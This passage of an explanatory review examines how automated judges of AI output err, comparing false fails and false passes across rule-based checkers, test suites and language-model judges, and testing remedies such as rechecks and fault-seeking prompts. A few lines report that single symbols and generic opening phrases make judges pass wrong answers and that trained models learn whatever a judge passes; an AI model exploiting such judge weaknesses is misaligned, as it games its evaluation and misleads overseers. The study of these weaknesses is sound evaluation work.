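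Three annotators marked the same criteria for 180 replies, which produced 1,152 judgments to compare with the judge's. Overall, the judge's "met" verdicts had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.74. On penalties the pattern reverses, with a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 1.00, but the judge is still strict because a met penalty lowers the score. It found all of the roughly 14 mistakes that the majority of annotators found and reported about 15 more. Grouping the errors by their effect on the score makes the direction of the bias clear. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

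| Type of criterion | Precision of "met" | Recall of "met" | Errors that lower the score | Errors that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50 | 0 |
| Service, required | 0.99 | 0.80 | 32 | 1 |
| Service, optional | 0.92 | 0.70 | 21 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0.48 | 1.00 | 15 | 0 |
| All | 0.94 | 0.74 | 118 | 5 |

On grounding criteria, whenever the judge and the majority disagreed, the judge had withheld credit that the majority gave. These disagreements made up 14.2% of all 351 grounding judgments, a total that includes those where the majority gave no credit. The judge's recall was 0.67, so it missed about a third of the criteria that the majority accepted. Treating 14.2% as the miss rate would understate it by more than half.

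### Moving the threshold

If a judge gives scores, an evaluator can lower the pass mark and count how many more good and bad answers pass. This distinguishes a high criterion from a blind spot, which the counts at a single pass mark can't do. A judge with a high criterion gives middling scores to the good answers it fails, so a lower pass mark recovers many of them before it passes many bad ones. A judge with a blind spot scores some good answers as low as the worst ones, so they still fail.

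Suppose two judges both produce the 72 true passes and 4 false passes seen earlier, at a pass mark of 0.5. The first requires a lot of evidence to pass an answer, while the second gives a score near zero to any correct answer written as a full sentence.

| Pass mark | High criterion: good answers passed, of 120 | High criterion: bad answers passed, of 80 | Blind spot: good answers passed, of 120 | Blind spot: bad answers passed, of 80 |
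|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 4 | 72 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 14 | 74 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 114 | 32 | 76 | 32 |

Lowering the pass mark to 0.3 makes the first judge pass 27 more good answers and 10 more bad ones, which may be worthwhile. The same change makes the second judge pass only 2 more good answers and 10 more bad ones. Fixing the second judge requires a better way of reading full sentences.

Shen reports results only at a pass mark of 0.5, so it is unclear whether the merge-conflict judge has a high criterion or a blind spot. Someone with the scores could check by moving the judge to a neutral criterion. If the judge has a high criterion and a d' of 3.0, the theory predicts that this would recover about 52 of the 64 false fails and let through seven or eight of the 111 bad resolutions. With a d' of 2.3, it would recover about 40 and let through 14. A much smaller recovery would suggest a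 blind spot. There is some reason to expect one, because in a minority of cases the data recorded the two versions at different lengths, such as two lines of the developer's code against a 24-line block from the tool. Shen notes that such a mismatch can make the judge reject a valid resolution. Changing the pass mark may do little for those cases.

Sometimes the pass mark is clearly the problem. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) tested automated judges on answers to trivia questions. One judge was ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by how much of its wording matches a reference answer in the same order. They rated the judges by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. On one model's answers, lowering ROUGE-L's pass mark from 0.3 to 0.1 raised its F1 from middling to good. Lowering a pass mark can't remove false passes, so the improvement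 must have come from passing correct answers that had been wrongly failed.

A judge that returns only a verdict has no pass mark to adjust. A possible substitute is to run the judge several times on each item and use the share of passes as a score, but this fails if the judge gives the same verdict every time.

### How many labels each estimate needs

Recall depends only on the good items and the false-pass rate only on the bad ones, so the total number of labels is a poor guide to how reliable either estimate is. In Shen's paper, a second judge assessed resolutions without seeing the developer's version. On one group of 20 labelled items, it had 15 true passes, 2 false passes, 2 true fails and 1 false fail. Its precision (88.2%) and recall (93.8%) were high, but the sample held only four bad items. Two of them passed, which is compatible with a false-pass rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%,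 so the sample can't show whether the judge is lenient or conservative.

These are rough requirements for independent items at 95% confidence:

| Estimate | What counts | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall near 65%, to within 10 points | good items | about 90 |
| Recall near 65%, to within 5 points | good items | about 350 |
| A false-pass rate below 5% | bad items, with no false pass | 59 |
| A false-pass rate below 1% | bad items, with no false pass | 299 |
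| An imbalance between false fails and false passes (mid-p) | errors, all in one direction | 5 |
| c to within about 0.25, for the judge in the table of 200 | both kinds | 120 good and 80 bad |

In the last row, about four-fifths of the uncertainty in c comes from the bad answers, because c depends heavily on the false-pass rate, which is based on only four cases.

When 97% of the work is good, an evaluator would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen items to get 300 bad ones. Deliberately including work that is likely to be bad, such as answers from weaker systems, reduces the labeling needed, though those answers may be unusually easy for the judge to reject. Choosing items by the judge's verdict is worse, because an evaluator who labels only the items the judge failed learns how many of those fails were wrong but nothing about the false passes.

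The best balance also depends on the purpose. Lee and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between good and bad items to correct a judge's average score as precisely as possible. They suggest a pilot of about ten items of each kind, followed by more labels for the kind that contributes more uncertainty. For a judge like Shen's, which makes nearly all its mistakes on good work, their method would use several good items for every bad one. Someone who wants to confirm that the judge almost never passes bad code needs mostly bad items.

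Many researchers don't check their automated judges against human verdicts. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated language, published from 2020 to 2026. Of the 61 that used an automated judge, 14 did this check.

### When the labels are the problem

Confusion counts can show that a judge is stricter than the human labels, but not which of them is right. In the merge-conflict data, all 64 disagreements were resolutions that the judge failed and the annotators passed. McNemar's test treats the judge and the labels symmetrically, so the same result would appear if the annotators had been too lenient and the "false fails" were bad work. The judge and the labels may also have measured different things. The labels recorded whether a resolution was desirable, while the judge compared it with what the developer had done, so a sound resolution that differed from the developer's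 could pass the first test and fail the second.

The group-memory benchmark provides better evidence, because three people marked every criterion. The judge agreed with the majority on 89.3% of judgments and with the strictest annotator on 91.5%, more often than that annotator agreed with the other two. This gives the objection some support, because part of the apparent bias is the judge marking like a strict human annotator.

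Strict human standards probably explain only a small part of the judge's disagreement with the majority. The judge agrees with the majority on 89.3% of marks, leaving 123 disagreements, and with the strictest annotator on 91.5%, leaving about 98. Treating the strictest annotator's marks as the truth would therefore remove only about a fifth of the disagreements. Among the missed criteria, Hu and colleagues found that the judge typically withheld credit when the reply stated the right fact in different words from the criterion. These are errors, because a strict human reader would accept a paraphrase.

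Who counts as the strictest annotator depends on who is on the panel. In an earlier check of whether the benchmark's questions were valid, Hu and colleagues set aside the work of an annotator who rejected 24% of them, when the three others rejected 5% to 10%. They decided that this annotator had read the guidelines more strictly than intended, and clarified them. That may well have been right, but removing the strictest annotator makes any automated judge look stricter by comparison.

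CAWCR has a sensible rule that it is safe to ignore errors in the observations if they are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. The group-memory benchmark does not meet that condition, because the annotators disagreed with one another on about 10% of judgments and the judge disagreed with the majority on about 11%.

Lenient labels can lower a judge's recall and, worse, hide its false passes. In the table of 200 answers, the annotators might wrongly accept 10 of the 80 bad answers, including the 4 that fooled the judge. The evaluator would then count 130 answers as good, of which the judge passes 76, and 70 as bad, of which it passes none. Precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 58%. Zero false passes can therefore mean either that the judge never accepts bad work or that the same plausible mistakes fooled both the judge and the annotators.

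Labels can also be too harsh. Chandra and colleagues graded their physics agents automatically, by comparing numerical answers with solutions from the experts who had contributed the problems. They initially marked several more of GPT-6-Astra's answers wrong than they did in the final grading. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and after the experts corrected these, all the disputed answers proved right.

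A mistake of this kind doesn't show up in the four counts. The grader properly follows the solution it has and fails a correct answer because the answer disagrees with that solution. The reference label is "bad" for the same reason, so the evaluator records a true fail.

Wrong or incomplete reference material can be the main source of wrongly failed work. Across the six benchmarks they audited, Ansari and colleagues attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to flawed questions or reference solutions, 95 to the graders and 19 to the models. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A random sample of answers would give different proportions, because on four of the benchmarks they looked only at questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, and a question with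 a wrong reference solution is very likely to be in that group.

An evaluator who suspects the labels are wrong can send disputed items to new experts without telling them which verdict came from the judge. The experts should also recheck some items on which the judge and annotators agreed. If they see only the disagreements, every label they change turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the judge can only look better. They would also miss the 4 bad answers that both the judge and the annotators passed.

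Another approach is to use a statistical model of annotator error, which treats the true verdict as unknown and estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement. Ilia and Aziz use such a model to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, along with each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The model gives a range of plausible values for each judge, which is wider where labels are scarce or people disagree. Such a model can detect one careless or unusually harsh annotator and give that person's verdicts less weight, provided the others err independently.

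Two markers can produce four combinations of verdicts on an item. The shares of these combinations must add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the base rate, and a recall and a false-pass rate for each marker. Many combinations of leniency and strictness therefore fit the data equally well, and the estimates depend heavily on the model's prior assumptions. Three markers produce eight combinations and seven independent numbers, which is just enough for the seven unknowns. Even then, the estimates hold only if the markers make their mistakes independently and do better than chance. Without the second condition, the data would fit equally well if every good answer were bad and every bad one good.

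Independence is the harder condition to meet. Exact match, ROUGE-L and similar scores all mark down a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, so adding more of them mostly repeats the same mistake. Annotators who share a lenient reading of the instructions also make the same mistakes. If all three accept an incomplete answer, a model of annotator error will label the answer as good and count a judge that failed it as wrong. Such a model can identify an annotator who disagrees with the group, but the evaluator needs outside evidence to find out whether the whole group is too lenient, such as a corrected derivation or the result of running a program.

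## How often judges are conservative, and how often lenient

Researchers have found both conservative and lenient judges. Nobody has drawn a random sample of the judges in use, so nobody knows what share are conservative. Researchers have only tested particular judges on particular tasks, and their studies don't all report the same rates. To make the results comparable, a judge counts as conservative here if its criterion c is above zero. Where a study omits the false-pass rate but publishes enough to work it out, the figure given here is calculated from its results.

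### Rule-based checkers

The answer about Acadia National Park is one of many good attempts that official rules reject. For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts at tasks from five web benchmarks, made by agents built on four language models. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9% against the experts' labels.

The published rates imply that 295 of the 1,106 attempts in the test set were good. The rules passed 165 of the good attempts and 32 of the 811 bad ones. That makes the false-pass rate 3.9% and c about 0.8. Both are close to the values for the invented judge in the table of 200 answers.

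The total hides large differences between benchmarks. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks on an office-workflow platform, the rules passed 34 of 37 good attempts and no bad ones. On WorkArena++, which has more complex tasks on the same platform, they passed 20 of 52 good attempts. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, they passed one of eight good attempts and three of about a hundred bad ones. Their precision there was 25%, but they were not lenient, since they failed nearly all the bad attempts.

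Mathematics checkers make fewer errors, and most of their errors are correct answers that they fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of judges used in training, where a language model is rewarded for answers that pass. Rule-based checkers of mathematics answers had a precision of at least 99% and an average recall of 86% to 93%. On general science questions, recall was 35% to 58%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of the correct answers and passed none of the wrong ones.

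One large audit in the review covered 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, and 38.5% of them were correct. The share of correct answers that the checkers rejected could be much lower. For example, if about 86% of all answers were correct, a checker that rejected every wrong answer and only 10% of the correct ones (a recall of 90%) would produce the same 38.5%.

Rule-based checkers can also pass wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the official answer is 10,000 or more. The tolerance is presumably meant to allow for rounding, but 10,001 is wrong when the question asks for an exact count and the answer is 10,000.

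### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs will pass. HumanEval is a widely used set of short Python problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the measured success of language models fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected.

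That 15.3% overstates the leniency of the original tests. When researchers inspected programs that had passed the original tests but failed the longer ones, only about half were wrong, so the longer tests had failed many correct programs. A stricter test suite, like a stricter annotator, is a doubtful source of reference labels because it can reject correct work.

Tests written for real software projects can reject correct work on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company created that benchmark partly because the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific, and some had nothing to do with the reported problem. The new version still had this fault. For *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark, a subset of problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems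 had tests that reject functionally correct submissions.

At least 16% of all the problems in the benchmark therefore have such tests. We can't calculate the tests' recall from the audit, because it counted problems with faulty tests, not correct solutions that failed. A faulty test might reject nearly every correct solution or only an unusual one. The 59.4% also can't be applied to the other problems, because OpenAI chose to audit ones that models often failed.

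Who writes the tests also matters. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, language models wrote replacement tests for software tasks whose original tests had let wrong fixes through. Of the replacements, 61.9% were defective and failed the official fix, which introduced false fails.

### Language models judging web tasks

Lù and colleagues also ran 12 language-model judges on the attempts they had used to test the rules. None reached a precision of 70%, and recall ranged from 71.5% to 89.8%. Precision was below recall for all 12, so each judge passed more attempts than had actually succeeded.

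Eight of these 12 judges still had a c above zero, which makes them at least slightly conservative, and the other four were lenient. Only 27% of the attempts were good, so even a modest false-pass rate produces many false passes. The judge with the highest precision, a version of GPT-4o, passed 245 of the 295 good attempts and 106 of the 811 bad ones. It failed 17% of the good attempts and passed 13% of the bad, which puts its c just above zero. The least precise judge, NNetNav, passed 27% of the bad attempts.

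A later judge exceeded the 70% precision ceiling by being much stricter. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced WebJudge, which uses a language model to list the requirements stated in the task, rate each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and keep those rated 3 or higher. The model then gives a verdict based on the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the agent's actions. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 47.8% on AgentRewardBench. It passed 141 good attempts and 31 bad ones, so it was slightly more conservative than the official rules.

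Its results on WorkArena++ are the most extreme, with a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 17.3%. Of the 52 good attempts, only nine passed, along with one bad attempt. The low recall is well established, but the precision is based on only ten passes, so its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

Xue and colleagues ran the same procedure with GPT-4o instead of o4-mini. Recall on AgentRewardBench rose to 71.2% and precision fell to 73.7%. Discrimination (d') changed little, from 1.7 to 1.9, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.9 to 0.4. The two judges therefore differed mainly in how much evidence they required for a pass.

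The researchers also tested both versions on their own benchmark, in which six agents attempted 300 tasks on live websites and at least two people labelled each attempt. On average, the o4-mini version agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of attempts and passed 3.8 percentage points fewer than the humans did. False fails and false passes therefore make up 14.3% of attempts together, and false fails exceed false passes by 3.8 points, so about 9% of attempts were false fails and 5% were false passes. Humans passed 39% of attempts, so recall was about 77% and the false-pass rate, the share of human-failed attempts that the judge passed, was about 9%.

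The same calculation for WebJudge with GPT-4o gives a recall of about 89% and a false-pass rate of about 20%, so this version was lenient on the live websites, although it was conservative on AgentRewardBench. The tasks, the agents and some of the judge's instructions differed between the two, so it is unclear from these results which of these caused the change. The effect of the model is clearer, because replacing o4-mini with GPT-4o lowered c by about 0.5 in both settings.

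### Other strict language-model judges

GPT-4o was clearly conservative when it marked answers about Korean fire-safety law for *Beyond Case Law*. It failed 15% of the good answers and passed about 3% of the bad ones. The judge of Java merge conflicts and the judge of group-chat replies were also conservative.

These judges all had something definite to compare the work with, such as an official answer, the developer's own code or a list of criteria. That may be why they were conservative, but other judges with an official answer have been lenient.

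Reward models, which are language models trained to score answers, can also be strict judges. Gupta and Joshi report that one of them, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct mathematics responses. Its reported false-pass rate was only 2.0%, but that test used artificially corrupted answers, so the rate could be different for mistakes that models make on their own.

### Lenient language-model judges

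The idea that language models are lenient judges goes back at least to *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested 11 language models and two string-matching rules as judges of nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Its estimate of leniency assumes that a judge gives the correct verdict with some probability and otherwise passes the answer with probability P₊. A P₊ above 0.5 means that the judge passes more answers than it fails in those other cases. P₊ was above 0.5 for seven of the eight language models with published estimates, including GPT-4 Turbo (0.69) and Llama-2 70B (0.99).

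Thakur and colleagues also found that the judges closest to the human verdicts tended to make more false fails than false passes. The share of correct answers can reconcile this with the leniency result. In their model, the rates at which a judge passes bad answers and fails good ones are in the ratio P₊ to 1 − P₊, so false fails outnumber false passes once the share of correct answers exceeds P₊. GPT-4 Turbo, though lenient, would therefore make more false fails if over 69% of the answers were correct. This explanation is less convincing for Llama-3 70B, which had a P₊ of 0.90, because more than 90% of the answers would have to be correct.

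In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found much stronger leniency on a harder task. Language models wrote feedback to help high-school students fix 366 buggy Python programs the students had written. Fourteen models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 pieces written by six of the feedback models, and found 5,520 valid and 453 invalid.

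Most of the judges passed over 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically also passed more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback (a specificity below 25%). The experts were generous in counting redundant explanations as valid. They labelled feedback invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that did not exist. A judge with a recall of 96% and a specificity of 25% would have a precision of 94% on this set, only slightly above the 92.4% it would get by passing everything.

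Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14, with a recall of 83.8% and a specificity of 53.5%. If those rates held across all the labelled feedback, it would make about 890 false fails and 210 false passes, with a precision of 95.6%. It is a real case of the base-rate trap because it was still lenient, passing 46.5% of the invalid feedback and failing only 16.2% of the valid feedback.

In Jain and colleagues' study, about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable because the judges did not follow the required output format. Repairs reduced this to 3.5%. The remaining problem verdicts are too few to overturn the finding that specificity was below 25%, though they make small differences between judges less reliable.

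Gupta and Joshi also found that judges marking work against a list of criteria were mostly lenient. In one study, a weak judge made 10.3% false passes and 6.8% false fails on medical criteria, and 19.8% false passes and 4.4% false fails on scientific ones. The reference labels came from a panel of stronger language models, so any leniency the panel shared with the judge would not appear in these figures.

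### Twenty-seven judges on the same attempts

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. Agents from four model families attempted tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled the annotators' disagreements. The final set has 1,019 attempts, 440 successful and 579 failed. All 27 judges received the same instructions, the last five screenshots, and a written record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

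Of the 27 judges, 23 were more likely to pass a bad attempt than to fail a good one. Qwen3-VL-30B, the most lenient, passed 99.8% of the good attempts and 53.7% of the bad ones, so about 310 bad attempts would have counted as successes. GPT-4o passed 96.8% of the good attempts and 31.0% of the bad ones.

The four conservative judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5, though GPT-5 was conservative by only about one percentage point. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, with a recall of 73.0% and a false-pass rate of 7.8%. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was close to neutral. It failed 8.9% of good attempts and passed 11.1% of bad ones.

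The general lean towards leniency is well supported, but there are exceptions, such as GPT-5.2. Sun and colleagues conclude that all judges share a leniency bias, and write that accepting an incomplete task is every judge's leading error and accounts for at least 48% of its mistakes. This can't be true of GPT-5.2, because in their own results it made about 119 false fails and 45 false passes, so false passes of every kind were only 27% of its errors.

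The annotators' standard may have made the judges look more lenient. Annotators failed any answer that the agent did not obtain or check through the computer, even if it was correct. The judges' instructions included the same rule, but a judge that applied it loosely would pass some correct answers that the annotators had failed.

Both tendencies were stronger on a set of 284 attempts that the researchers chose because they were hard to judge, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. GPT-5.2's recall fell to 30.2%, while Qwen3-VL-30B passed 98.5% of the bad attempts. Because of how the attempts were chosen, these rates do not describe ordinary use.

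### Does the kind of judge settle the direction?

On a simple reading, this evidence suggests that rule-based checkers are conservative, while test suites and language models are lenient. The best support comes from MATH-500, where the rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. On the same problems, a language-model judge failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones.

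Gupta and Joshi reject this reading. They think the direction of a judge's bias depends on what it checks and who built it. The evidence on test suites fits their view better, since tests for short exercises miss errors, while tests for real projects can require details that a correct fix doesn't need. But none of these studies measured both error rates for a test suite against reliable labels, so their results don't give a value of c for any test suite.

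Rules that compare an answer with a stored one tend to be conservative. They were conservative on the web benchmarks and in mathematics, and their low recall in science suggests the same there. How conservative they were varied widely, and a rule can also be too loose, like the checker that accepts answers off by one.

The same language model can be conservative in one evaluation and lenient in another. GPT-4o was conservative on fire-safety law, nearly neutral as the judge that Lù and colleagues built, and lenient on OSReward. It became more conservative when Xue and colleagues used it in WebJudge on the AgentRewardBench attempts, with c rising from about 0.1 to 0.4, so the procedure around a model also affects its bias, as Gupta and Joshi would expect.

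Their account leaves out the choice of model, which also matters. On OSReward, some judges were strict and others lenient, even though the task, instructions and labels were the same for all of them. Knowing which company made a model is not much help in predicting which it will be. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was strict and its GPT-4o lenient. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was strict, while its Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.5% of good attempts and 19.7% of bad ones.

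A judge's error rates can also depend on the work it judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without access to official answers that passed 32% of wrong answers from weaker models, rising to 83% as the models became stronger. It failed 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Testing this judge only on easy problems would have missed most of its false fails.

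In the table, a dash marks a figure that the study neither reports nor implies. "Near neutral" means the two error rates differ by no more than about four percentage points.

| Task | Judge | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks, AgentRewardBench | Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 3.9% | conservative |
| Web tasks, AgentRewardBench | GPT-4o, most precise of 12 judges | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13.1% | near neutral |
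| Web tasks, AgentRewardBench | WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 3.8% | conservative |
| Web tasks, WorkArena++ only | WebJudge with o4-mini | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.3% | conservative |
| Web tasks, AgentRewardBench | WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 9.2% | conservative |
| Web tasks, live websites | WebJudge with o4-mini | about 85% | about 77% | about 9% | conservative |
| Web tasks, live websites | WebJudge with GPT-4o | about 74% | about 89% | about 20% | lenient |
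| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Rule-based checker | 100% | 89.6% | 0% | conservative |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Language model | – | 83.8% | 33.6% | lenient |
| General science questions | Rule-based checkers | – | 35–58% | – | probably conservative |
| Fixes to Python projects | SWE-bench Verified tests | – | – | – | unknown; some tests reject correct fixes |
| Fire-safety law | GPT-4o | 98.6% | 85.0% | 3.2% | conservative |
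| Trivia questions | GPT-4 Turbo | – | about 96% | about 9% | lenient |
| Programming feedback | Most of 14 language models | about 94% | above 96% | above 75% | lenient |
| Programming feedback | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 96% | 83.8% | 46.5% | lenient |
| Computer use, OSReward | GPT-5.2 | 87.7% | 73.0% | 7.8% | conservative |
| Computer use, OSReward | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.2% | 91.1% | 11.1% | near neutral |
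| Computer use, OSReward | GPT-4o | 70.4% | 96.8% | 31.0% | lenient |
| Computer use, OSReward | Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.5% | 99.8% | 53.7% | lenient |

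## Why judges withhold passes, and what restores them

A judge can fail good work for several reasons, and they need different remedies. Lowering the pass mark can help if the judge is unsure, but not if it can't recognize what makes the work good. Most remedies work by turning fails into passes, so they can also pass bad work. A study that counts only the good answers recovered leaves out any bad answers that now pass too.

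### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Rule-based checkers fail many correct answers because they compare form as well as meaning. The audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers described earlier comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). A language model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and the researchers kept the answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected. Two other language models then marked these answers again and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of the accepted answers and found one mistake. The true share could be higher, since an answer was excluded if either model wrongly rejected it.

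The most common problem was a difference in ordinary wording, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Differences in formatting came next, then notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). Some of the examples are debatable. Xu and colleagues list 1.3% as an acceptable form of 1.27%, though many teachers would mark it wrong.

The checker gives these answers the same verdict as wrong ones, and it has no passing score to lower. The remedy, TinyV, is a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reviews only the answers Prime Verifier has rejected. It uses the question, the reference and the answer to judge whether the rejection was a mistake. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also uses language models to recheck answers that the rules rejected, and finds that larger models do this better.

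The cost of any such recheck follows from two rates. Suppose it passes a share r of the good answers that the rules rejected and a share s of the bad ones. Then

new recall = t + (1 − t)r

new false-pass rate = f + (1 − f)s

Rechecking only the rejected answers can't lower recall or the false-pass rate, because it can only add passes. If the language-model judge from the MATH-500 comparison rechecked the answers the rules rejected and kept its usual rates, recall would rise from 89.6% to about 98%, but the false-pass rate would rise from zero to 33.6%. A recheck is worthwhile only if it passes a much smaller share of wrong answers than that.

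The value of s matters even more in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge passes. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic opening phrases raised the average false-pass rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

Xu and colleagues used TinyV to train Qwen2.5-7B, which added about 6% to the computation. On 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to check, the trained model scored 68.7%, compared with 58.6% after training with Prime Verifier alone. A language model marked those answers. On three other benchmarks, which Prime Verifier marked, training with TinyV raised two scores by about one point and lowered the third by about the same amount. The benefit was therefore mostly limited to questions that Prime Verifier's rules handle badly.

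### Prompts that ask for faults

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five language models judge programs for more than 700 programming tasks without running tests. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second also asked for an explanation. The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, a reason and a corrected program. The results below are for HumanEval, which supplied 164 programs of each kind.

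| Judge | False fails: verdict only | False fails: explain | False fails: explain and fix | False passes: verdict only | False passes: explain | False passes: explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
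| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

All five judges were more conservative with the full prompt than with the verdict-only prompt. Their criterion c was between 0.4 and 0.7 with the verdict-only prompt and between 0.6 and 1.7 with the full one. Discrimination hardly changed for Gemini, Claude and Mistral, so the full prompt mainly raised their criterion. The tradeoff was poor. On MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, GPT-4o's false fails rose from 184 to 451 while its false passes fell from 19 to nearly none. It rejected about 14 more correct programs for each extra buggy one it caught.

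Asking for an explanation did not always make a judge stricter, since Gemini and Mistral then failed slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs. Adding a request for a fix raised false fails for four of the five judges. The full prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so if the models replied in that order, writing the explanation can't have caused the false fails. More likely, the requests for an explanation and a fix biased the verdict by implying that the program had a fault.

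When judges failed correct programs, they mostly cited bugs that did not exist and rarely complained about style or speed. Of 4,190 explanations for these false fails, 48.2% cited a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would go wrong. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that was not in the task.

A year earlier, Jin and Chen (2025) tried two new prompts in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*. In the first, a two-phase prompt, they asked the judge to list what the requirement demands and then check the code against each item. In the second, they asked it to describe what the code should do and what it does, and then compare the two. They didn't ask for a fix in either prompt. The table shows the share of correct programs that each judge passed.

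| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict only | Two-phase | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 52.4% | 72.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 63.7% | 48.3% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 59.1% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 66.5% | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 78.0% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MBPP | 56.9% | 66.1% | 62.7% |

Recall usually rose, but the two-phase prompt lowered GPT-4o's by 15 points on MBPP. The study used only correct programs, so a judge that always answered yes would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how many buggy programs the new prompts would let through. The recall figures are also less dependable than the direction of the changes, since GPT-4o's recall on HumanEval with a verdict-only prompt was 52.4% in this study and 73.8% in the later one.

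The 2026 study measured the drawbacks of a different remedy, a filter that runs the judge's proposed correction. When a judge fails a program and offers a correction, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes, and the correction either behaves identically or breaks something, the verdict becomes a pass. If the original fails and the correction passes, the fail stands. If both fail, the filter uses only the benchmark's tests, and the judge gets up to two more attempts. The figures are averages over the five judges with the full prompt, calculated from the published rates.

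| Benchmark | False fails before | False fails after | False passes before | False passes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter has access to the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs should pass by design, so this trade-off is less impressive than it looks. Running those tests without any judge would have done better. The result is therefore a weak guide to code without tests, where a language-model judge would be most useful.

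Telling a judge to be a tough critic also lowers its marks. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, added three lines to a judge's instructions, including "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". The judge, GPT-OSS 120B, marked explanations from four models on a scale of 1 to 5. Average marks fell on nearly every criterion and became more spread out. Overton takes the wider spread as a sign of sharper judgement, but there was no answer key, so the harsher marks may not have gone to the worse explanations.

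Results are more mixed in studies that give judges the correct answers. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small language models. Giving the best judges six different personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, changed their accuracy by at most 0.55%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models on 600 answers to very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. Detailed instructions with examples left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the share of errors that were false passes from 81.3% to 52.4%. At 21 errors per 600 answers, that means about 6 fewer false passes and 6 more false fails. Switching models changed the false-pass share of errors by up to 56.1 percentage points, so the choice of model can matter more than the instructions.

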